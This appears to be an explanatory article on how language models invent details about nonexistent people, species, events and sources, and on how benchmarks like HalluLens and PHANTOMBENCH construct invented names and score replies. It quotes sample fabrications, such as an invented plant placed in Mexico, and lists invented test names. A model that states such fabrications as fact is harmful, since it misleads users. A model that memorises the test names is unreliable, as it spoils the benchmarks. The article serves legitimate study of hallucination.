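# How language models invent details about people, events and sources that do not exist

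## What counts as fabrication about something that does not exist

Many people use large language models, computer programs that produce text in reply to a prompt, to look things up. Sometimes the thing they ask about does not exist. A user may have misremembered a book title or copied a court case that another program made up, or a researcher may have invented a species as a test. The model may reply that it has no information or that there is no such thing, or it may supply details such as an author, a date or a habitat. Researchers usually treat supplying such details as a form of hallucination, the field's general word for output that has no basis. Fabrication is a narrower term for stating specific details about a nonexistent entity as fact. A nonexistent entity is a person, thing, event or source that has never existed but that a prompt names as if it were real.

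In one example from *HalluLens*, a set of hallucination tests from Meta and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked models about a plant, "Koponeniella brandegeei", whose name they had made by shuffling words between real species names. One of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, from early 2024, replied that the species belongs to the genus Koponeniella and is "a flowering plant native to Mexico". It added that this was about all the factual information it could "confidently provide".

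The first of those statements can be inferred from the name. The second is the fabrication. The third sounds cautious, and Bang and colleagues do describe the Claude models' style as conservative, but it makes the first two seem reliable.

### The range of replies

Other replies to the same kind of question make weaker claims. The weakest is a plain statement of unfamiliarity. When asked about an invented animal, "Roncus basilice", one model replied that it could find no specific information and suggested a misspelling. Denying that the thing exists is a stronger claim, and models often hedge it. One reply about an invented medicine, "Kiwiflam Berry Transpules", was that it "does not appear to be a recognized medical product", which could also be true of a real product that nobody has catalogued.

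A model can also guess and say that it is guessing. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026), a test with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, has a category for replies that break a name into its parts and offer what the parts might imply. Hedged fabrication, such as the Koponeniella reply, looks similar. But a marked guess leaves open whether the plant exists ("if there is such a species, the name suggests Mexico"), while hedged fabrication treats the plant as real and hedges only about how much more can be said about it. Confident fabrication has no hedge. Bang and colleagues quote a reply stating that "Cheumatopsyche cingulatus", another invented animal, is an earthworm of the family Megascolecidae.

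Abstention usually means declining to give the requested details because the model does not know the entity or doubts that it exists. It is less clear which replies qualify. Jung and Gonen count guesses labeled as guesses, requests for more context, and suggestions that the user meant something else. They also count replies that withhold a detail while treating the thing as real, such as saying that a term "is not something that was released at a certain point". That seems too generous, because a user would still come away believing the term exists, even though the reply gives no date.

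Many replies also mix abstention with invention. Jung and Gonen asked three models where the "Delta Air train crash" took place, an event they had invented. Gemma 3 12B, a Google model, placed it in North Tarrytown, New York. Mistral 7B replied that this was not a widely known incident and then described a shuttle train colliding at Los Angeles airport in November 2017. Jung and Gonen read 64 replies that counted as abstentions. Of these, 23 made specific claims about related things, and 11 of the 23 contained something false or nonexistent. That is about one in six of the abstentions, though the sample is small.

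### How a model comes to write such a reply

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a fragment of a word. The model computes a probability for every possible next token given all the text so far, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the model runs again. No step in this loop checks a list of plant species. After a Latin name and the words "is a", the probable continuations are the ones that follow Latin names in encyclopaedias, and after "native to", almost nothing but a place will fit.

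"Mexico" may have been a reasonable inference from the name, stated as fact. Botanists have given the epithet *brandegeei* to real plants in honour of T. S. Brandegee, an American who collected in Baja California. The answer was probably not the result of random sampling, because Bang and colleagues ran every model at temperature zero, where it picks the most probable token each time.

The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers run the model over a vast body of text and adjust its internal numbers so that it assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Dolma, the collection used to pretrain the open model OLMo-7B, holds more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers, code, books and encyclopaedias. After pretraining, the model continues documents fluently but is a poor assistant. Developers then train it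 to be an assistant in post-training, which commonly begins with example conversations that the model learns to imitate.

Preference-based training usually follows. People or other models compare replies to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers then adjust the model to produce replies more like the preferred ones. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers train a second model to predict the human ratings and use it to score new replies.

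Training a model on human ratings can produce sycophancy, a tendency to go along with what the user appears to believe or want, even when this makes its replies less accurate. Raters have opinions and limited time, and often they cannot check a claim. If they tend to prefer replies that agree with them or deliver what they asked for, the model learns that preference. Someone who asks when a festival began evidently thinks the festival exists, and a reply that gives a year goes along with that belief.

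Fabrication does not require sycophancy, though. A model without preference-based training will also complete a sentence about Koponeniella brandegeei, and the user's opinion plays no part in that. An invented date looks the same whichever process produced it, so a single reply is not enough to identify the cause. Determining whether training favours answering over admitting ignorance requires evidence from many replies.

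### Questions that take existence for granted

The festival question contains an existence presupposition. The standard example is "The present King of France is wise", said when France has no king. Bertrand Russell held in 1905 that such sentences are false because they claim, in part, that there is a king. P. F. Strawson replied in 1950 that a speaker takes the king's existence for granted and does not assert it. If there is no king, the sentence can be neither true nor false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Presupposition* (2011) gives the definition that grew out of Strawson's view: one sentence presupposes another if and only if the second is true whenever the first is either true or false.

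Proper names work the same way. *Presupposition* (Rumfitt, 1998) uses the example "Kepler died in misery", which presupposes that there was such a person as Kepler. Denying that he died in misery, or asking whether he did, presupposes the same thing. The usual test for a presupposition is whether it survives negation and questioning like this. A presupposing question is awkward to answer well because both "yes" and "no" leave the assumption in place. To correct it, the person or program replying has to challenge the assumption instead of answering the question. "When was X founded?" presupposes that X exists, while "Does X exist?" is neutral.

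People rarely mount such challenges in conversation, and usually they are right not to. Instead, listeners add whatever the speaker took for granted, which linguists call accommodation. Lauri Karttunen, who described it in 1974, thought that talk which relies on it was "the rule rather than the exception". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, accommodation works best when the new information is unremarkable and connects with something already familiar; a bare name is hard to accommodate. Test prompts tend to supply that connection. Bang and colleagues asked about "a bookstore in Hong Kong named Storyhouse", and most listeners would readily accept that Hong Kong has one more bookstore. Models may accommodate such details because the human writing they were trained on presumably contains many cases where doing so was right, but this explanation is conjecture.

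### Neighbouring cases

Fictional entities are one of several kinds of thing that are easy to confuse with nonexistent entities. A story establishes facts about a fictional entity, so a reply about it can be right or wrong. For example, Sherlock Holmes lives in Baker Street, so a model that puts him in Glasgow has made a mistake. No story establishes facts about a nonexistent entity such as Koponeniella brandegeei.

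Obscure entities are real but appear rarely or never in a model's training data. Bang and colleagues mention *Nesomys narindaensis*, an extinct rodent from north-western Madagascar. A model may have almost as little information about it as about an invented species, and models do seem to treat obscure and invented things alike. Jung and Gonen compared invented concepts with rare ones (at most 15 appearances in Dolma) and common ones (at least 500), across eight models and several types of question. Abstention rates on invented concepts correlated at 0.755 with those on rare concepts, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. "I have no information about that" is an honest answer about either species, but saying that the species does not exist is correct only for the invented one.

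The same goes for things newer than the training data. A company founded last month is real, but a model whose data ended a year ago has no information about it. The problem also affects test design. Jung and Gonen treat a concept as nonexistent if it never appears in Dolma, whose text runs only to 2023. They acknowledge that they may have wrongly counted some terms as nonexistent because the terms were coined later or were missing from Dolma for some other reason.

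A different difficulty arises when something that does not exist shares its name with something real. Storyhouse, for example, is a real theatre and library in Chester, England. A reply that places it in Chester invents nothing, but one that says its library is in Hong Kong contains a fabrication, even though each detail may be true of some real thing.

A made-up name is harder to classify when it turns out to belong to a private person. If a tester combines a common first name with a common surname, someone probably has that name. The classification then depends more on what the prompt describes than on the name. If the prompt asks about a seventeenth-century astronomer and the only person with that name is a living accountant, the question is still about a nonexistent entity. If the prompt gives only the name, the entity is better classed as obscure. Saying that no such person exists would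 then be false, and an invented biography might harm someone. In both cases the right reply is that the model does not recognize the person, which is a practical reason to prefer that reply when the model cannot tell which case applies. For privacy reasons, Jung and Gonen left out names likely to refer to people when they drew on one of their source datasets, which avoided part of the problem.

Some invented terms also read like ordinary descriptions. One of Jung and Gonen's is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug and dermatitis is inflammation of the skin, so a reader who has never met the phrase can work out what it would mean. It seems harsh to call it fabrication when a model does the same and explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole. But if the model also gives a year in which doctors first identified the condition, it has fabricated that date.

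Requests for fiction fall outside the definition. Someone who asks for an entry on an imaginary plant wants invented details, and the entry is neither presented nor taken as fact. Bang and colleagues make the same exception, and they relied on it to get some of their test names by asking models to brainstorm names for new businesses and for events in a work of fiction.

### Hallucination and factual error

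Bang and colleagues distinguish two faults that other writers often merge: factual errors, where the output conflicts with the world, and hallucinations, where it conflicts with the model's training data or prompt. They call a hallucination extrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the training data and the prompt neither supports nor refutes it, and intrinsic if the output is inconsistent with the prompt. Their examples show that factual errors and hallucinations can each occur without the other.

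| Reply | Consistent with training data and prompt? | True of the world? |
|---|---|---|
| A model whose data end in September 2023 gives Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, after the Paris Games of 2024 | Yes | No |
| A document in the prompt puts the 2024 Games on Mars; asked where they took place according to the document, the model answers Paris | No | Yes |
| A model states that Cape Town hosted the latest Summer Olympics | No | No |
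| A model describes the unique collections of novels at Storyhouse in Hong Kong | No | No |

Researchers disagree about whether to separate hallucinations from factual errors. Two much-cited surveys from 2023 count errors about the world as hallucinations, and Bang and colleagues object that this confuses the remedies. Abstaining more often reduces a model's hallucinations but adds no knowledge, whereas retrieved documents can correct an outdated answer. Bang and colleagues' own definition is hard to apply directly because it depends on a mismatch between a model's output and its training data, which outsiders can seldom inspect. They avoid this problem by using invented names, since no company's training data should contain facts about something that never existed.

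Normally, then, nothing in the training data supports a detail about a nonexistent entity, and nothing in the world makes it true. Russell and Strawson would agree that such a detail is not true, though on Strawson's view it is arguably not exactly false either. Yablo, in *Non-Catastrophic Presupposition Failure*, discusses a contrast that Strawson himself noticed. "The King of France is bald" strikes people as impossible to assess, while "The King of France is behind that door" strikes them as false. Fabricated details differ in a similar way. Nobody can check the petals of a plant that does not exist, but a claim that it grows in Mexico is also a claim about Mexico, and a complete list of Mexican plants would refute it.

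Bang and colleagues do not count output as hallucination if any part of the training data supports it. By their definition, a model that repeats a hoax about an invented explorer from its training data is wrong but has not hallucinated. A similar exception applies when the user's prompt supplies the false details and the model repeats them.

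## How tests with invented names are built and scored

Unlike a test of ordinary factual knowledge, a test built on invented names doesn't need an answer key that someone has to write and keep current. The tester only has to check whether a reply gives specific details about something invented, such as the animal "Penapis lusitanica". The hard parts are finding unused names that look real and sorting thousands of free-form replies.

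### Making the names

The simplest method is to shuffle the parts of real names, as Bang and colleagues did for MixedEntities, one half of their test. They took the names of animals, plants and bacteria from ITIS, an open database that they describe as holding over 145,000 taxonomic records, and the names of medicines from a list of 250,000 drugs. Within each of these four domains, they swapped words between names and kept 2,000 combinations that the source did not contain.

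Every word in a name made this way is real, so the name looks right and part of it usually means something. For example, Cheumatopsyche, from the earthworm reply quoted earlier, is a real genus of caddisflies. A model that called "Cheumatopsyche cingulatus" a caddisfly would be making a sensible inference, even though nobody has described such a species.

Shuffling suits names with a fixed form. For things that people name more freely, Bang and colleagues used language models to invent names. This half of the test, GeneratedEntities, covers six types of business, six types of event and 25 types of product. Each business belongs to a named city and each event to a named country. One product is a printer from the brand "JetPrintIMIO". A full set has 300 businesses, 300 events and 50 products, so three sets contain 1,950 names.

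If a single model wrote all the names, the results would depend on which model it was. Mistral Nemo, a small model from the French company Mistral, had its lowest fabrication rate (74.62%) on names it had invented itself, which suggests that models partly recognize their own inventions. But names from Llama 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model, were harder for both GPT-4o and Llama itself, so recognition cannot be the whole explanation. Bang and colleagues therefore rotated the work among these three models, with two proposing names and the third combining them. When they replaced GPT-4o with a Claude 3 model, the three models they compared ranked in the same order. All three models that wrote names were also among the 13 being tested, which a stricter design would avoid.

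Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) used words further removed from real names in *Examining LLMs' Uncertainty Expression Towards Questions Outside Parametric Knowledge*. One part of their test, UnknownBench, is called NEC, for "non-existent concepts". It uses invented words from online fantasy name generators to stand for animals, sports, foods, countries, medicines and everyday objects. They wrote 10 to 15 question templates for each kind of concept and filled them with the invented words to make 2,078 questions. They made another 2,072 questions with real words as a control group. The control group is important because a model that declined every question would get a perfect score on the invented words alone.

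Another part of UnknownBench puts the invented words into real questions that people had asked. *Prudent Silence or Foolish Babble?* (2023), another version of the same paper, gives the example "What is the orange stuff on my Wazzasoft?", in which "Wazzasoft" replaces "sushi". A reader could suspect that the word is invented without knowing anything about food.

Jung and Gonen also started from real names for PHANTOMBENCH, but cut them into smaller pieces. To make terms, they split words at common prefixes and suffixes and joined the front of one word to the back of another, combining "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule". They then replaced half the words of a real term with words drawn from a pool of real and blended words, which turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry".

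For events and other entities, Jung and Gonen counted the two- and three-word sequences that recur within a category. They used frequent sequences, such as "Battle for" among historical events, as frames and filled them with rarer words, such as "Wagner". The results include "Battle for Wagner" and a supposed conference called "Methods in Intelligent Human". The collection has 62,411 names in 17 categories, and 28,347 of them are in a single category of recombined medical terms. The reported averages weight each category equally, so 300 invented natural disasters count as much as all of those medical terms.

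How the names are made has a large effect on the results. All 13 models that Bang and colleagues tested fabricated more often on the shuffled names than on the names that models had invented; for GPT-4o the rates were 66% and 19%. The two halves of the test also ranked the models somewhat differently. Kendall's τ, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from −1 to 1, was 0.59, which means that about 62 of the 78 possible pairs of models came out in the same order on both halves. Bang and colleagues regard this as strong consistency, but a fabrication rate still depends on the kind of name as well as the model, so quoting it for the model alone is misleading.

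### Checking that a name is unused

| Set of names | Example | Size | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedEntities | "Penapis lusitanica" (animal) | 8,000 names | Absent from the source database |
| GeneratedEntities | "JetPrintIMIO" (printer brand) | 1,950 names | No match in Brave Search |
| NEC | Words of the "Wazzasoft" kind | 2,078 questions | Authors' own reading |
| PHANTOMBENCH | "entermolecule chemistry" | 62,411 names | No exact match in Dolma |

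If a check lets through a name that is already in use, a model that correctly describes the real thing will be counted as fabricating. Mistakenly rejecting an unused name does little harm, because the supply of names is practically unlimited.

A reference database is a good check only if it is complete. Biologists have described about two million species, so most of them are missing from a database of the size that Bang and colleagues give for ITIS. A random pair of Latin words will seldom match one of the missing species, but it can, especially if it includes a common epithet like *lusitanica* ("from Portugal"), which botanists and zoologists have attached to many genera. Drug lists have a similar gap, since brands differ between countries and are introduced and discontinued over time.

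Web search covers more, but search engines return something for almost any query, so the tester has to decide what counts as a match. Storyhouse, the name of a supposed Hong Kong bookstore, is also the name of a theatre in Chester, so the check either looked for the name and the place together or missed the theatre. Search results also change over time, and a small shop without a website may never appear in them.

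Jung and Gonen's check is the easiest to repeat, because Dolma is a fixed collection of text. They searched it with Infini-gram, a tool for finding word sequences in very large collections, and tried every name with four patterns of capitalization. Dolma has gaps and stops in 2023, and the check also misses variants of a name because it looks for exact strings of characters. A hyphen, a plural or a change of word order is enough to hide a match. For example, a search for "levamisole dermatitis" would miss a doctor's mention of "dermatitis due to levamisole", and the name would appear unused.

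Liu and colleagues checked their synthetic questions by hand to confirm which ones had answers. A human reader will notice if a name generator produces an ordinary English word, but can miss a match with a village, surname or brand they don't know.

Invented names that turn out to be in use probably have little effect on most published fabrication rates. If one name in a hundred were in use, the error could add at most about one percentage point to the rate. That would hardly change a measured rate of 60%, but it could account for half of a measured rate of 2%.

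### Deciding whether a reply is a fabrication

Liu and colleagues scored replies by searching them for keywords that signal abstention, apology or denial. They report that the results were close to human judgment, and the method needs almost no computing power, but it can clearly misclassify some replies. A reply with an apology for limited knowledge followed by a detailed description of the Wazzasoft would count as an abstention, while a reply that treats the word as a joke might contain none of the keywords.

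The answerable questions serve as a control and give a rough idea of the noise in the scoring. Llama 2 7B, in its base version without post-training, was scored as refusing 7.4% of the unanswerable questions across UnknownBench and 7.1% of the answerable ones. A model that recognized invented words would show a larger gap, so many of these apparent refusals may just be text that happened to contain a keyword.

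The larger tests use a model judge, a language model that labels another model's replies. The judge's instructions differ between tests, which affects the scores. Bang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B, itself one of the models under test, to label whether each reply showed a belief that the thing exists. Jung and Gonen used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label whether the model abstained, and they defined abstention broadly enough to include answering a revised version of the question. If a reply withholds a date but treats the thing as real, Jung and Gonen count it as an abstention, but it should count as accepting the name under Bang and colleagues' criterion. Rates from the two tests would therefore not be comparable even if the names were the same.

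A model can also decline to answer for reasons unrelated to the name. Google's Gemma 2 models would not discuss any medicine, real or invented. After reading a sample of their replies, Bang and colleagues manually set these models' fabrication rate for medicines to zero. The zero is accurate, since the models invented nothing, but it lowers the 9B model's average fabrication rate on MixedEntities from 78% (for animals, plants and bacteria alone) to 59%. Questions about real medicines would have shown that the models were not declining because they recognized the names as invented.

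To find out how reliable their judge was, Bang and colleagues compared it with human assessments on 440 replies from 11 models. The two agreed on 94.77%, which is 417 replies, and disagreed on 23. What this does to a measured fabrication rate depends on how high the true rate is. Assume that the humans were right and that the judge mislabels fabrications and abstentions equally often, with an error rate *e* of 5.23%. If the true fabrication rate is *t*, then

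measured rate = *t*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *t*)*e*.

If a model's true fabrication rate is 2%, fabrications that the judge labels correctly add 1.9 percentage points to the measured rate and abstentions that it mislabels add 5.1, for a total of about 7%. Most of that measured rate is judge error. If the true rate is 40%, the contributions are 37.9 and 3.1 points, and the measured rate is about 41% because the judge's errors in the two directions nearly cancel. Judge error also shrinks the differences between good models. A model with a true rate of 4% would have a measured rate of 8.8%, so it would look only about a quarter worse than the 2% model despite fabricating twice as often.

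However, the assumption of symmetric errors cannot hold in every case. If it did, no model would be expected to score below 5.2%, but Llama 3.1 405B scored 2.28% on GeneratedEntities. The judge must rarely have mistaken an abstention for a fabrication in that model's replies, at least. The disagreements may have involved other models, or they may mostly have been fabrications that the judge missed. If 40% of the 440 replies were fabrications and the judge missed 23 of them, its miss rate would be 13%, and true rates of 2% and 40% would be measured as about 1.7% and 35%. The single agreement figure is compatible with either explanation. Correcting a low score would require a separate rate for each kind of error, preferably for each model.

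Jung and Gonen validated their judge differently, by comparing it with four people who labeled 120 replies. They left out one person at a time and used a statistical test to check whether the judge agreed with the other three about as well as that person did. The judge passed for all four people, with an allowance of 0.15 in its favor because a model is cheaper than a human annotator. This is decent evidence that the judge can stand in for one of these annotators, but it does not provide an error rate for the formula above.

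When a test also includes real names, testers can score refusals as attempts to detect unanswerable questions. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) used UnknownBench this way in *Stick to What You Know*, a study of how fine-tuning affects hallucination, with equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. Recall is the share of unanswerable questions that a model refuses, and precision is the share of its refusals that fall on unanswerable questions. Their most cautious model had a recall of 66% and a precision of 71% on the NEC questions.

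Precision depends heavily on the mix of questions. The two figures imply that the model also refused about 27% of the questions about real things. If only one question in a hundred were about something nonexistent, which may be closer to ordinary use, only about one refusal in forty would be a response to such a question.

### What the abstentions contain

Replies labeled as abstentions can differ in what else they contain. Jung and Gonen had Gemini 2.5 Flash sort them into five kinds: admissions of uncertainty, suggestions of an alternative, requests for context, guesses based on the parts of the name, and replies that assume the thing exists but don't give the detail asked for. When a reply matched several kinds, the model chose the best fit.

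Most models gave a similar mix of types of response for invented names and rare real ones. Presumption was more frequent for common real concepts, where it is often the right response because many real concepts have no date or place of origin.

The "alternative" kind of reply is the most useful when the user has made a mistake, but it can also introduce unchecked facts. When asked about the invented "Delta Air train crash", Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B replied that no such event seemed to be well documented. It then mentioned a Delta plane that was briefly grounded in 2017 because of a train derailment near the Atlanta airport, a story the user would still have to check.

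Jung and Gonen found false side claims in 11 of 64 abstentions, or 17.2%. With a sample this small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere between about 10% and 28%. If the share is 17.2%, a model that fabricates on 20% of questions and abstains on the rest would make false side claims in about 14% of all its replies. Around a third of its replies would then contain something untrue, although its fabrication rate on the test would be 20%.

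### Whether invented names resemble real questions

Some of these names are hard to imagine in a real question, such as "Hama Battle of Fort" and "triathlon at the Shooting Championships" in PHANTOMBENCH. If models treat such names as garbled text, their replies may be weak evidence of how they respond to questions about a plausible invented conference or disease.

Jung and Gonen tested this by having two fluent English speakers rate invented names and rare real ones on a 5-point scale. The speakers rated the names for plausibility (whether the name looks realistic and well formed) and specificity (whether it picks out something definite).

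| Rating | Invented (mean) | Rare and real (mean) | p-value | Agreement between raters (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terms: plausibility | 3.89 | 3.50 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Terms: specificity | 3.06 | 3.25 | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Entities: plausibility | 3.71 | 4.29 | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Entities: specificity | 2.64 | 3.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two groups were alike, and κ measures how much the raters agreed beyond chance, with 1 as perfect agreement. The only significant difference is in the last row, where the invented entities seemed vaguer than the real ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that their invented names are plausible but that it is still difficult to make invented entities as specific as real ones.

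The evidence that the invented names are plausible is weak. The samples were 50 terms and 60 entities, with only 10 and 12 rare real names for comparison, so the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The invented terms scored higher than the real ones, but the two raters barely agreed on which terms were plausible (κ = 0.06). For entities, the real names scored more than half a point higher than the invented ones, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance.

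Models' behavior provides a better answer to the objection. As the previous section noted, abstention rates on invented names correlated at 0.755 with those on rare real names, but at only 0.322 with those on common ones. Each correlation rests on 64 comparisons (eight models, four types of question, and terms and entities separately). General caution alone would not explain this gap, because models that decline more of everything would also raise the correlation with common names. Models seem to respond to unfamiliarity, whether or not the unfamiliar thing exists.

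A correlation of 0.755 leaves over 40% of the variation in one answering rate unexplained by the other. The 64 comparisons are also not independent, because the same eight models appear in all of them. Invented names are still a reasonable proxy for how readily a model answers questions about obscure things. They don't measure how accurate those answers are, because any description of an invented disease is wrong, whereas a description of a real rare disease may be correct.

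The invented names may also differ from those in real questions. People who ask about something nonexistent have often misremembered something real, such as a title with one wrong word, and none of these sets includes such mistakes. The best reply to them names what the user probably meant. A model that is good at this might still do badly on entirely invented names, or the other way round.

### After the names are published

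Published test questions can end up in a model's training data. Liu and colleagues put their UnknownBench data online in 2023, and Becker and colleagues were still using it in August 2026. By then, a developer training on web text could have included the questions without noticing. The model might have learned that these particular words are fake, which would improve its score without changing how it responds to other invented words. This matters less for Becker and colleagues because they mainly compare versions of one base model that they fine-tuned themselves, and all of these share whatever the base model had already seen. It matters more in comparisons between models from different companies, since some may have been trained on the questions and others not.

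Bang and colleagues address leakage by making new names for each evaluation. Different laboratories therefore test on somewhat different questions, so the results have to be stable from one set to the next. Model rankings stayed consistent across three runs. Rebuilding GeneratedEntities also requires models to invent the names, and companies withdraw old models. Because the difficulty of the names depended on which model invented them, scores from later rebuilds may not be comparable with the original scores.

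Even if a test uses new names, developers can still train for it by copying the way the names are made. A developer could shuffle a million species names and train a model to decline questions about all of them. The measured fabrication rate would fall, but the model might also start declining questions about real species with unfamiliar names, because the two kinds of name look alike. Bang and colleagues call the general problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people optimize for it. Testing with rare real names from the same sources would help to detect such a model. Jung and Gonen have a comparison set of this kind, and their method can start from any list of real names, so a tester can also switch to a subject that developers are unlikely to have trained for.

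Publishing a test can put its invented names on the web, so an earlier check that a name was unused may no longer hold. A person or a model searching the web for "Penapis lusitanica" today may find the paper that made it up.

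## How often models fabricate, and how this has changed across generations

Early evidence of fabrication came from single conversations. In June 2022, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* about questions he and David Bender had asked GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020. When they asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, GPT-3 answered October 2016. Hofstadter concluded that the model was unaware of its own ignorance.

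He chose his examples for their effect, so they don't show how often GPT-3 did this. They also differ from most later tests because the bridge and Egypt are real and only the event is invented. Common sense is enough to reject that event, but it is much less help with an invented beetle.

### The models of 2024

Bang and colleagues published fabrication rates for 13 models from 2024. In the table below, the number before "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The average gives equal weight to the shuffled names and the names that models had invented.

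| Model | Shuffled names (%) | Model-invented names (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 11.5 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.8 | 6.6 | 13.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.7 | 7.3 | 24.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 48.1 | 11.2 | 29.6 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 60.5 | 13.4 | 36.9 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 69.1 | 10.4 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 58.7 | 21.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.9 | 14.8 | 40.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 61.0 | 20.9 | 41.0 |
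| GPT-4o | 65.9 | 18.7 | 42.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 64.5 | 34.2 | 49.4 |
| Mistral Nemo | 90.9 | 76.1 | 83.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.7 | 78.0 | 86.4 |

In their discussion, Bang and colleagues mistakenly describe the model-invented names as the harder half. They also write that larger models generally did better. This is true of Qwen and the largest Llama, but the 70B version of Llama 3.1 fabricated almost twice as often as the 8B version, and the two Gemma models fabricated equally often.

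GPT-4o came tenth, although it gave the most correct answers (53%) on a companion test of facts from Wikipedia. Its wider knowledge evidently did not make it more cautious about names it could not have known. Llama 3.1 8B came second, partly because it often declined to answer. It also declined 83% of the Wikipedia questions.

### Small and large models on PHANTOMBENCH

In 2026, Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025. They asked six small open models four types of question about every invented name in PHANTOMBENCH. Gemma 3 12B had the highest average fabrication rate at 73.3%, followed by Mistral 7B at 33.9%, Gemma 2 9B at 16.5%, Qwen 3 8B at 10.3%, Qwen 2.5 7B at 9.1% and Llama 3.1 8B at 7.3%.

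The gap between the best and worst models is even wider for some kinds of name. When Jung and Gonen asked for the dates of 920 invented festivals, Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain on 97% of them, and Llama 3.1 8B on only two (0.2%). The models are roughly similar in size and came out within a year of each other, so the difference must come largely from how Google and Meta trained them. As on the Wikipedia questions, Llama's good result is partly due to general caution, since Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names also tended to abstain more on real ones.

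For other models they used two smaller sets, one of 1,060 terms and one of 1,200 entities. The figures below are averages across the four types of question.

| Model | Invented terms (%) | Invented entities (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 15.3 | 27.5 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 7.2 | 19.3 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 5.3 | 12.6 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 4.1 | 9.9 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 9.6 | 27.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.3 | 5.1 |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.3 | 21.0 |
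| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.8 | 33.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.0 | 31.8 |

Qwen 3 models fabricate steadily less as they get larger, up to 14B, but the 32B model fabricates much more. When asked where an invented entity was or took place, the 14B model fabricated an answer 16% of the time and the 32B model 43%, more than even the 1.7B model (33%). Each question was asked about 1,200 names, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

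Size may not explain the reversal at 32B either. Alibaba trained the 32B model with its full sequence of post-training steps, but produced the smaller ones largely by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. That difference in training could explain the reversal. Llama shows a similar reversal between 8B and 70B in both Bang and colleagues' test and this one, but in Bang and colleagues' test the 405B model did better than both. So within a family, size alone is a poor guide to how often a model fabricates.

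Gemini 2.5 Pro, released in 2025, was probably the most capable model in the test, but it fabricated details about invented entities more often than any of the Qwen 3 models did, including one with 1.7 billion parameters.

### Reasoning models

Developers train reasoning models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. On PHANTOMBENCH, these models did well when asked directly whether something exists, but badly on most other questions. DeepSeek-R1 32B, a Qwen model trained on the output of a larger reasoning model from DeepSeek, had an average fabrication rate of 47% over the two smaller sets. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, reached 49% at its low reasoning-effort setting.

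Jung and Gonen conclude that reasoning models fabricate more than others. Their comparison can't show that reasoning is the cause, because they did not test the models from which the two reasoning models were made. Gemma 3 12B, which is not a reasoning model, fabricated more than both.

AbstentionBench, a separate test by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues, gives more direct evidence about the cause. According to Jung and Gonen's summary, reasoning training made models worse at declining to answer a wide range of unanswerable questions. Many such questions are about real things and are unanswerable for other reasons, such as a missing detail, so the result may not fully apply to questions about invented names.

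GPT-OSS 20B's average rate fell from 49% at low reasoning effort to 36% at medium effort. Jung and Gonen infer that a bigger reasoning budget does not by itself raise the rate, and suggest that the extra steps may help a model recall what it knows.

At medium effort, the model often used up its token allowance before it reached an answer, and only finished replies were scored. When asked where an invented term came from, it finished 24.5% of its replies at medium effort and 99.8% at low effort. At medium effort, 44% of the finished replies were fabrications, or about 11% of all the questions. If every unfinished reply had also ended in a fabrication, the total would be 86%. The low-effort rate of 73% is between 11% and 86%, so the model could fabricate more or less often at medium effort than at low effort.

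The same calculation is inconclusive for six of the other seven combinations of question and name type. The exception is the meaning of invented terms, where the model finished 80% of its replies at medium effort. Even if every unfinished reply had been a fabrication, the rate would be 52.5%, compared with 54.7% at low effort. The improvement is therefore certain in one of the eight combinations, where it is at least about two percentage points. At high effort the model finished so few replies that Jung and Gonen reported no rates.

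### Specialist models

A hospital or law firm might expect a model with extra training in its field to notice a made-up term from that field. Jung and Gonen compared three specialist models with the general models they were built from.

| Field | General model | Rate (%) | Specialist model | Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Gemma 3 4B | 90.1 | MedGemma 4B | 47.2 |
| Medicine | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 66.8 | BioMistral 7B | 76.0 |
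| Law | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 63.8 | SaulLM 7B | 89.7 |

These comparisons are cleaner than the ones for reasoning, because each pair shares a starting point and a size. The results are still mixed. MedGemma fabricated at just over half its parent's rate, though it had the most room to improve and still fabricated on almost half of the questions. SaulLM fabricated on nine out of ten questions about legal terms that do not exist. Three pairs are too few to show what made the difference, but they do show that training in a field does not always make a model more cautious about that field's vocabulary.

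### Tests that include newer models

The most encouraging figures for invented names come from Münch, Safaei and colleagues, in *Assessing LLM Knowledge Calibration for Microbial Taxonomy*, an online report from the Helmholtz Centre for Infection Research in Germany. They made up 200 microbe names and asked 57 models to rate their knowledge of each as limited, intermediate or extensive. Two of the three versions of the question also offered "NA", for no information. The most advanced models claimed intermediate or extensive knowledge on at most 0.5% of the questions, and the weakest on about 65%. If "limited" also counts as a false claim, the range becomes roughly 0.5% to 92%.

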